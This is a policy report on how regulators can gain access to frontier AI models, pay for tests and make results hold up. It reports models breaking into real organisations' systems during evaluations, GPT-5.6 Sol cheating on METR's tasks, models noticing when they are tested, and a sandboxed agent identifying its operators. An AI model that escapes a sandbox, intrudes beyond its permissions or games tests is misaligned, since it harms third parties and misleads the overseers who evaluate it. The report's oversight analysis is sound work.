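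Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading a text and writing its answer. Researchers can train a small program to recognise patterns in them, such as the one that appears when a model treats a situation as a test. They can then suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. This is one of the few ways to study a model like Mythos 5.2, which often voices suspicion that it is being tested. Activations may also help testers find backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour when a certain phrase appears. A tester who can only send questions would have to guess the phrase, and Stephen Casper and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that such black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks.

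With a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters), a regulator could run any experiment in private and repeat it years later, when the company may have retired the model. But a thief who copied the weights could also run the model and strip out its safeguards, so the regulator's computers would become a target for foreign intelligence services.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a way round this problem. They put an Anthropic model and AISI's biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. AISI never received a copy of the model, and Anthropic never saw the questions, although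 it could read the code that fed them in. The evaluation took under two hours. The method suits fixed lists of questions, but researchers who need to watch a model work for hours and change the experiment as they go would find it restrictive. The set-up would also need more capacity to hold the largest models.

Records differ from the other levels because a company can hand them over without giving access to the model. They include source code, training data, internal test results and logs of how staff use the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls access to these records "outside-the-box" access. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A regulator would not have found those cases from the model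 weights alone.

Records also let researchers rerun an incident to see how often a model repeats the behaviour. Anthropic restarted the transcript of AISI's Mythos 5 test many times from the same point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Researchers could not have found this difference between models from the original incident alone.

### Britain loses and regains access

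AISI has never had a legal right to access companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have let it test their models voluntarily, and until 2026 this arrangement worked well. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out before Anthropic released the model. By July 2026, AISI's staff were attacking the monitoring systems that companies use internally on their own models, which is deeper access than most regulators get.

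The first warning came in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended access to both. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but at first only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Similar American organisations did get the model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

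Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard.

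Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied Washington to reverse course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that it had done so, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan confirmed the news in a speech the next day and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives. By then AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). In November AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

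Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, AISI was without some of the newest American models for nearly six weeks, and four of them apparently reached users without AISI testing them. It could still test Opus 5.5 after release, because anyone can buy access to it, but not Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners may use.

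The sources disagree about why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to the American request, which would fit the official's claim that the policy covered every new model. But AISI had tested Astra only days earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons. AISI had also just published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real people's systems. Nothing suggests that AISI lost access because of this, but testers who need a company's permission for the next model will consider that risk before they publish.

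Voluntary access gave Britain models without safeguards, and a view of companies' internal monitoring, years before any law could have done so. Companies may also be franker with a research institute than with an authority that can fine them. But voluntary access provides no remedy when a company or its government changes its mind. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Narayan was asked how long the new arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any agreement is. His planned amendments to Britain's cyber security bill deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, but Muncaster's account of them mentions no power to demand a model.

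A British law would not have settled the matter either. If the US government forbids a company to export a model, the company can't obey a British order to hand it over. Britain could at most keep the model off its own market until AISI has tested it. The same threat would be stronger coming from the European Union, because its market is larger.

### What the AI Act lets the AI Office demand

Since 2 August 2026, companies that break the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have risked fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act's provisions on evidence are Article 91, which covers documents, and Article 92, which covers access to the model itself.

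Under Article 91, the AI Office can require any documentation or other information it needs to check that a company is meeting its obligations. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If that information is not enough to judge compliance, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it has to consult the AI Board, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for access.

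The article mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the detail. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for every kind of access that the company gives its own employees, which would normally include fine-tuning and versions without safeguards. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a company can't slow the testers down.

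The Commission can also order the company to stop logging what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could read the regulator's private questions and train its next model to answer them well. The secure enclave trial prevented this with hardware, while the regulation relies on a legal order, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company had complied.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose from a standing list, or hire a firm through ordinary procurement. To judge whether experts are independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and any contract with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which matters because METR and most other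 experienced evaluators have worked with developers. The company can object in writing to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert isn't independent.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

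On paper, the AI Office can reach every level in the table, but generally only once a model is on the market. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before that point, though not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx explains. The Commission's exception for escaped models that affect the EU market doesn't help an evaluator examine a model before it escapes. The law gives the AI Office deep access to models that customers are already using, whereas AISI usually gets models before release, even though it has no such law.

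So far the AI Office has used only its power to demand information. On 29 August, besides its requests on security and testing, it sent more than 30 companies a second set about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq. The security requests also asked what access the companies give external evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*. Asking about this access is a sensible use of Article 91, because companies can hardly tell the AI Office that it is impossible to provide access they already give others.

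Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered these requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies in early November. The further questions of 6 November concerned the incidents and also reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said that the office always starts with information requests but could also open investigations.

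The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. An open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results. The Commission said in September that it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these environments exist, the AI Office would have nowhere safe to run a model if it ordered a company to hand over the weights.

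The new powers have changed little so far, as the experience of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows. It got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA has no power under Article 92 and had to wait for the company's decision, even though the AI Office could in principle have ordered access.

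### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Among other things, he proposed that companies take in evaluators from outside organisations, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators would work inside the company on its own systems, much as its employees do.

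On-site evaluation is hard to improve on for security, because the weights and logs never leave the building. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) described it as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", and set out technical and legal protections for remote testing instead. If the companies keep their pledges, at least one obstacle, their own reluctance, will be gone. Embedded evaluators could also reach the seventh level of access, which remote testers almost never get. They could read training logs, see a model before it has a name, and notice when staff start giving it more freedom.

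The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they work every day beside the people they inspect. But the NRC employs them, receives their reports and limits how long they may stay at one plant so that they don't come to think like its staff. Embedded AI evaluators would come from private organisations that the company has agreed to admit. If an evaluator finds something embarrassing, the company can decline to renew the arrangement. It may also control what the evaluator tells outsiders. A regulator should welcome embedded evaluators but ask to approve who they are, receive their reports at the same time as the company, and hear from the company before it ends a placement.

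Embedding evaluators in companies gives a regulator outside the United States deeper access to models, but not more dependable access. A US government that asks companies to keep models from British testers may also object to non-American evaluators working inside the companies' most sensitive systems.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A regulator can download an open-weight model and immediately have the first six levels of access without asking permission. It can remove the safeguards, train the model further, study its activations and publish everything except the dangerous parts. Neither the US government nor American developers can take the model back, so this kind of work could continue when AISI's access to American models stopped in September.

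Open models seem good enough for developing methods and for studying dangers that closed models posed half a year ago. AISI estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models can finish tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as these open models can, though two later models exceeded the trend.

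Open-weight models are a poor guide to the newest abilities, which a regulator most needs to know about before a release. An experiment on DeepSeek's model can't show whether Anthropic's filters work, how much of OpenAI's research its own models do, or whether a closed model behaves differently when it notices a test. The answers depend on the company as much as on the technology. The lag behind closed models may differ between hazards, and AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks. Developers can also stop publishing weights whenever they like.

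Open models are therefore most useful for training staff, who can learn to fine-tune a model, build detectors for its activations and make their mistakes on a model that everyone already has. When a company or a court gives them two weeks with a closed model, they will know what to do with it. A regulator that can show working methods can also better explain why it needs access to activations, and a company will find it harder to call the request a fishing expedition.

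### A minimum access agreement

A regulator needs a written agreement with each developer, on the same terms for all, so that no company can complain that it gives more than its rivals. This is true even if the regulator has legal powers, because an order under a provision like Article 92 of the EU AI Act is slow and hostile, and routine tests should not require one. Neither the Act nor the British arrangements set out such an agreement in full, so the figures below are judgements about what the tests need.

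For each new frontier model, the regulator should get an interface without filters and with refusals reduced as far as the company can manage. It should also see the model's full reasoning and be able to fine-tune the model on the company's servers. It should get access to activations when it can name the question it would use them to answer. It should not routinely ask for the weights, because the gain rarely justifies the risk of theft. After a serious incident, the company should give the regulator the transcripts and let it replay them. Anthropic did its own replay with Mythos 5.

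Giving testers access four weeks before release is a reasonable minimum. A red team can sometimes find a jailbreak in hours, but tests with human participants take weeks, and the company needs time to fix what the testers find. The version they test should be close to the final one, since AISI found that an early version of Mythos Preview did worse on its simulated networks than a later one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so under this rule it would have had to submit Opus 5.5 before Mythos 5.1 was out. To limit the burden, the agreement should let the company release the model when the four weeks end, whether or not the testers have finished. Small updates could have a shorter period.

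**Internal models.** When a company starts to use a model widely in-house that is more capable than any it has released, it should tell the regulator and provide access within a few weeks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was for a model that customers could not use. An agreement that gives access only from release would miss both cases. Companies will resist this term most strongly, because unreleased models are their most closely guarded secrets. A regulator that can't get access should at least ask for notice and the results of the company's own tests.

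The regulator should decide what it publishes. The company should have a short period, perhaps ten working days, to point out trade secrets and unfixed flaws, but no veto. The agreement should also let the regulator announce that a company has refused or withdrawn access. In September the public learned from newspapers that AISI had lost access.

**Security.** The regulator's security duties should be as strict as the company's, because AISI's test of Mythos 5 reached real people. Testers should run dangerous models on networks with no route to the internet, watch them while they run, and be able to stop them at once. Ordinary sandboxes leak more than one might expect. In an earlier AISI experiment, an open-source agent in a sandbox inferred the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite the team's first attempts to prevent this. AISI tightened its security again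 in October and said work remained.

There is good reason to stop the company from recording the regulator's questions, but without a record, nobody will be able to reconstruct what went wrong. The regulator should therefore keep full logs itself and give the company the relevant part within a day if a model escapes. The company should disclose any earlier escapes before the tests begin. It should also tell the regulator promptly if another government asks it to withhold a model, unless the law forbids disclosure.

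## Estimating the compute

An access agreement lets a regulator test a model, but someone has to supply the computing power, or compute, for every test. A regulator can run a useful set of hacking tests for a few thousand dollars, but training a model as capable as Anthropic's or OpenAI's would take more chips than any regulator could realistically own.

### Four uses of compute

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A regulator has four uses for compute, which differ in how much they need and whose chips they run on. The amounts in the table are planning estimates.

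| Use | Whose chips | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | The company's, paid for by the token | $4,000 to $190,000 per model |
| Improving elicitation by fine-tuning | The company's for closed models, the regulator's for open-weight ones | About 5,000 GPU-hours per experiment |
| Interpretability and safeguard research on open-weight models | The regulator's | About 900,000 GPU-hours a year |
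| Training research models from scratch | The regulator's | About 700,000 GPU-hours for a model well below the frontier |

A regulator needs no GPUs of its own to evaluate a closed model, because the model runs on the company's servers and the regulator pays for tokens. It also needs ordinary servers to host the simulated computers and networks in which the model works, and these have to run without interruption for days.

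Fine-tuning a closed model also happens on the company's servers, since the weights stay there, but the regulator can fine-tune an open-weight model itself. An experiment that occupies 64 GPUs for three days uses about 4,600 GPU-hours, so a hundred such experiments a year use about 460,000. Fine-tuning also increases the compute needed for evaluation, because testers have to rerun the tests on each altered version.

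Interpretability research needs chips that the regulator controls, because researchers read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. Storing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece before the model runs. A hundred of these GPUs would hold several copies for a team that studies activations and tries to break safeguards, and would supply 876,000 GPU-hours in a year of constant use.

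Training from scratch is the only use of compute that needs thousands of chips at once. It is also the use that regulators can most easily give up, although they cannot study some questions without it.

### What happened when AISI raised the token limits

Testers used to stop models early to save money. Older models got lost in long tasks and couldn't recover from mistakes, so giving them more compute mostly raised the cost without improving the results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed with the models released in November 2025.

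AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each gave some of its own private hacking tasks to models released before and during that month. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Models can only hold a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that compresses the record of earlier work and lets the model keep track of it.

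Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change the verdict on it. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

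AISI said it had run too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them. The study covered only hacking, and results from METR suggested that the pattern might not hold for all software engineering.

In July AISI followed up with more subjects in *More compute, more capability*. The researchers raised the token limit step by step on several benchmarks and recorded the success rate at each step, as well as how reliably models succeeded, how many tokens they used and how hard a task they could finish.

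| Benchmark | Subject | Token limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Hacking | Up to 50 million, and over 100 million for the latest models | About 8% of tasks needed 10 million or more, and the latest models kept improving above 100 million |
| TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mathematics and academic questions | Up to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
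| HealthBench | Healthcare | Usual budget | Every model stopped improving within it |

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model that gives health advice gets no such feedback. A regulator should therefore use most of its tokens to test for hacking, automated AI research and attempts to escape control. Tests of written advice about weapons may need far fewer, though an agent that can test its designs in scientific software may benefit from extra compute as a hacking agent does.

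The models also seem to be improving faster when tested with larger budgets. The 4.7-month doubling time AISI published in February came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours with the smaller limit to about 14 hours with the larger one.

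The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger limit and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Over four months, a horizon that doubles every 45 days grows about sixfold, while one that doubles every 80 days grows less than threefold. A government that planned its defences around the slower figure would prepare far too late. The 14-hour figure deserves some caution, though, because the longest tasks in AISI's set in May took an expert 8 to 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure comes from extending a fitted curve past anything the models attempted.

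### Why a small budget understates the hazard

A token limit constrains long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task. The number of tokens an agent needed rose in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the minimum number of tokens by 1.6 to 2. Agents needed millions of tokens for a task that would take a human an hour.

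A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those most resemble a real attack. In The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that no model could take over the network.

The error is also larger for newer models, because they make better use of long runs. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A regulator that keeps the same limit for every model, for fairness, will underestimate the newest models the most. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

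Attackers can exceed the tester's limit, but they have to pay for the extra compute. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the money spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a rough estimate of what an attacker would spend. An attack that costs $50 per success could come from teenagers, while one that costs $50,000 would come from governments and organised gangs. As token prices fall, teenagers can afford the more expensive attack even if the model hasn't improved.

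Small fixed budgets can be reasonable. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, tests models on 40 hacking challenges with one attempt each, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. Everyone can afford to repeat such a test, and nobody can raise a score by spending more. *CT0* also warns that a score reported without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model. Such a test is good for ranking models and tracking them over time, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe.

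### The minimum informative budget

AISI is still working to define a "minimum informative budget" to address this problem. The idea is to keep raising the limit until the model stops finishing harder tasks. Failures are then evidence about the model's ability, because they are no longer likely to mean only that the run ended too soon.

A team could begin with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and raise it to 10 million, 50 million and 100 million, noting which additional tasks the model solves at each limit and stopping when an increase adds none. A single run at 50 million tokens also shows which tasks the model had finished by 10 million, so the team doesn't need to rerun the whole set at every limit. But a model that is told how many tokens remain may work differently under a smaller limit, so the team should check a few tasks with the smaller limit in force.

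The strongest models may not reach such a stopping point at a price the regulator can afford. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them were still improving at the end. But the gains shrank, and past a certain budget, which varied by system and task, starting new attempts improved results more than continuing one. A regulator can therefore spread its tokens over several attempts once it reaches that point.

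If the score is still rising at the largest budget the regulator can afford, the regulator should report it as a lower bound and state the budget. It should also set a maximum budget it can justify, such as the most that the attackers it worries about could plausibly spend. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones, but a regulator should not clear a model based on such a prediction until the methods have a track record.

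### Pricing a test campaign

The cost of an evaluation is the number of tasks times the attempts per task times the cost per attempt. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt in its March study, and always less than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for some hard ones.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) gives a second price, for long tasks. It presents 68 unsolved problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Testing one model therefore costs at most $20,400. The table uses both prices.

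| Campaign | Tasks | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest: hacking only | 80 | 5 | $10 | $4,000 |
| Epoch AI's mathematics test | 68 | 1 | $300 | $20,400 |
| Large, part one: tasks lasting hours, several hazards | 400 | 10 | $10 | $40,000 |
| Large, part two: tasks lasting days | 50 | 10 | $300 | $150,000 |
| Large campaign, both parts | 450 | 10 | | $190,000 |

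The 50 longest tasks account for nearly four-fifths of the large campaign. Cutting them would save the most money but would also remove the most informative results.

The repeats matter because a few attempts can miss a real hazard. If a hazard appears in one attempt out of ten on average, five attempts would miss it 59% of the time, and ten would miss it 35% of the time. Epoch AI found the same problem in its test. In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and the total rose to 5. Astra solved two of the additional problems in only one attempt out of three. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, so the large campaign in the table costs about what a determined tester already spends on one model.

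Epoch AI undercounted Astra's spending because OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices and the researchers used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had cost $545–572. The paper still puts the official run at roughly $20,000, but about 65 attempts at $545–572 each come to more than $35,000. The researchers corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices, which removed one. During the run, the model had paced itself using a count that overstated its remaining budget.

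A regulator that tests models before release will often face this problem, since an unreleased model may have no price. It should set its limits in tokens and get the company to state a price, or waive the charge, in the access agreement. The agreement also has to guarantee enough capacity. Fifty tasks with ten attempts of up to 72 hours each could take 36,000 hours of agent time. Finishing in four weeks would require about 54 agents running around the clock.

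A dozen large campaigns a year would cost about $2.3 million, a small part of the annual budget of a body the size of AISI, but longer tasks would quickly raise the cost. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. At the highest price per token implied by AISI's March study, a billion-token attempt would cost $1,200, and the second part of the large campaign would then cost $600,000 per model.

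Elicitation also multiplies these costs. A team that tries 20 versions of its prompts and tools on the 80 hacking tasks, once each, spends $16,000 before the real test begins, four times the cost of the modest campaign. That money is usually well spent, because running the real test with a weak set-up wastes the money spent on it.

Even with a generous budget, a regulator can't be sure what the best systems can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The best model's official score was 3%. The comparison mixes different models and unknown amounts of compute, so it is weak evidence about the effect of budget alone. But it does show that a published test result can fall far behind what a company can do internally within two months.

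### Britain's public machines

Britain has built public supercomputers for AI through its AI Research Resource programme. The larger of the first two, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). It ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. DSIT, the department that houses AISI, plans to expand the programme from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, according to its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). One exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second.

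The roadmap guarantees AISI dedicated access and lets the institute decide how to use it, but doesn't specify a number of chips or hours. AISI's promise of "ample compute" to recruits is no more precise. Other users' allowances give an idea of what is possible. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from Britain's public research funder, offers projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months.

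The largest of those grants would cover both the hundred fine-tuning experiments and the year of interpretability research estimated earlier, which together need about 1.34 million GPU-hours, less than 3% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. For research on open-weight models, then, a regulator in a country with a decent public supercomputer needs a guaranteed share of that machine rather than its own. It also needs a sealed-off part of the machine for dangerous work, because researchers who have stripped the safeguards from a model shouldn't run it on a system they share with start-ups and universities.

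AISI can't run closed models such as Claude and GPT on Isambard-AI, however, because they run only where their developers allow. The same limit applies to the commercial cloud computing that DSIT plans to buy alongside its supercomputers, mainly for running finished models. AISI therefore needs to buy tokens to test closed models, and only the developers and their partners sell them.

Companies have begun to give compute away. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged compute worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. NVIDIA says most of it will support the wider research community, and a share will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. This helps AISI indirectly, by training people and producing methods. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the firms giving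 £200 million in credits for their own models to a planned British biosecurity laboratory, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. A regulator should be wary of paying for its tests with credits from the company it is testing, since the company could then decide how many tests the regulator can run. Tokens are cheap enough at the ordinary price that the regulator doesn't need to take this risk.

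### What a regulator loses by not training at the frontier

Frontier developers build at a far larger scale than any public programme. OpenAI's Stargate project was aiming for two million GPUs in the United States, according to City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* (September 2025). That is more than 360 times the number in Isambard-AI. NVIDIA (2025) announced that private companies planned to install up to 120,000 newer chips in Britain by the end of 2026. A single training run uses only some of a developer's chips, but developers seldom disclose what share.

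The AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, gives a rough measure of what a public machine could train. At its full theoretical speed, the AI Research Resource would reach it in five and a half days. Real training is far slower, partly because the exaFLOP figure counts the fastest and least precise arithmetic. At a tenth of the theoretical speed, the run would take nearly two months and block every other user. At that speed, a model with a tenth of the compute would take five or six days and about 700,000 GPU-hours, which a regulator could reasonably ask for once a year. Start-ups already do similar work. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes Cosine, which is training a large coding model on Isambard-AI.

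Waiting won't close the gap. DSIT plans to expand the public resource twentyfold by 2030, but in the same document it expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

The questions a regulator can't answer without training frontier models are mostly about how hazards arise during training. It can't find out at first hand whether a model with ten times the compute would cross a danger threshold, or at what point in training an ability appeared. It also can't run the cleanest experiment on deception, which is to train two frontier models that differ in one respect and compare how often each hides what it is doing. Only a developer can show what leaving dangerous biology out of the training data does to a frontier model, including how much less useful the model becomes.

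A regulator can answer part of this with small models. The NRC learned about full-size reactors from rigs of increasing size, and a regulator could likewise train a series of increasingly large models and look for a trend. The method is weaker for AI because an ability or unwanted behavior may be absent from every model the regulator can afford to train, whereas water boils the same way in small and large reactors. When a trend from small models matters to a decision, the regulator should ask the developer to repeat the experiment at full scale or share the intermediate versions it saved during training.

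A regulator with little compute can still study most of the urgent questions. Testers don't need to have trained a model to find out what it can do, whether its safeguards hold and whether it breaks out of a sandbox. Experiments with people also need little compute, even when volunteers work with a chatbot for 16 hours. AISI's research on persuasion relied partly on small open models. If money is short, a regulator should pay for long test runs before it pays for any training.

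## Making results reliable enough to act on

If a regulator restricts a model because of a test result, the company that built the model will try to show the result is wrong. The company knows the model better than the regulator does, can rerun the test with its own staff, and loses money for as long as the restriction lasts. The regulator has to prepare for that dispute before it runs the test.

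### What a finding has to survive

The company will ask for the tasks, the scoring rules and the full record of each attempt. The regulator can hand over the records, but if it shares every task, the company can train its next model on them. It could instead show the company a few tasks it is about to retire and let an independent expert check the rest in confidence. It should also write down and date the scoring rules before the first run. Otherwise the company can argue that the regulator chose them to get the result it wanted.

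Other people have to be able to repeat the work. A second team with the same model and instructions won't get exactly the same score, but it should reach the same verdict. Repeating a test requires the version of the model that was tested, so the access agreement should oblige the company to keep that version available until any dispute is over.

The result also needs a margin of error. Suppose a regulator has announced that it will restrict any model that completes at least 40% of its simulated attacks. If a model scores 45%, give or take ten points, its true rate could be below the threshold, and the regulator should decide in advance what it will do with such a score.

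The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on the measure. A two-week delay is a small burden and the regulator can undo it, so a preliminary result may justify one. The AI Act's interim measures follow the same logic. Permanently taking a model off the market requires much more evidence.

How far a regulator can rely on a test result also depends on the kind of claim it supports. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines which safety claims still hold if a model behaves differently under test. The claim that a model can do something holds, because testers saw it happen. A claim about how often the model will do it in ordinary use is weaker, and a claim that it will do so less often than some limit may be false. A regulator therefore has stronger evidence when it restricts a model for an ability that testers saw than when it clears a model because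 they saw no such ability.

### An estimate between 11 hours and 270

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced a number that could support neither decision. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. (AISI's time horizons for hacking use 80%.)

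GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that broke the rules | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
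| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a fault. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly if the shortcuts had been closed. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval runs to more than five working years.

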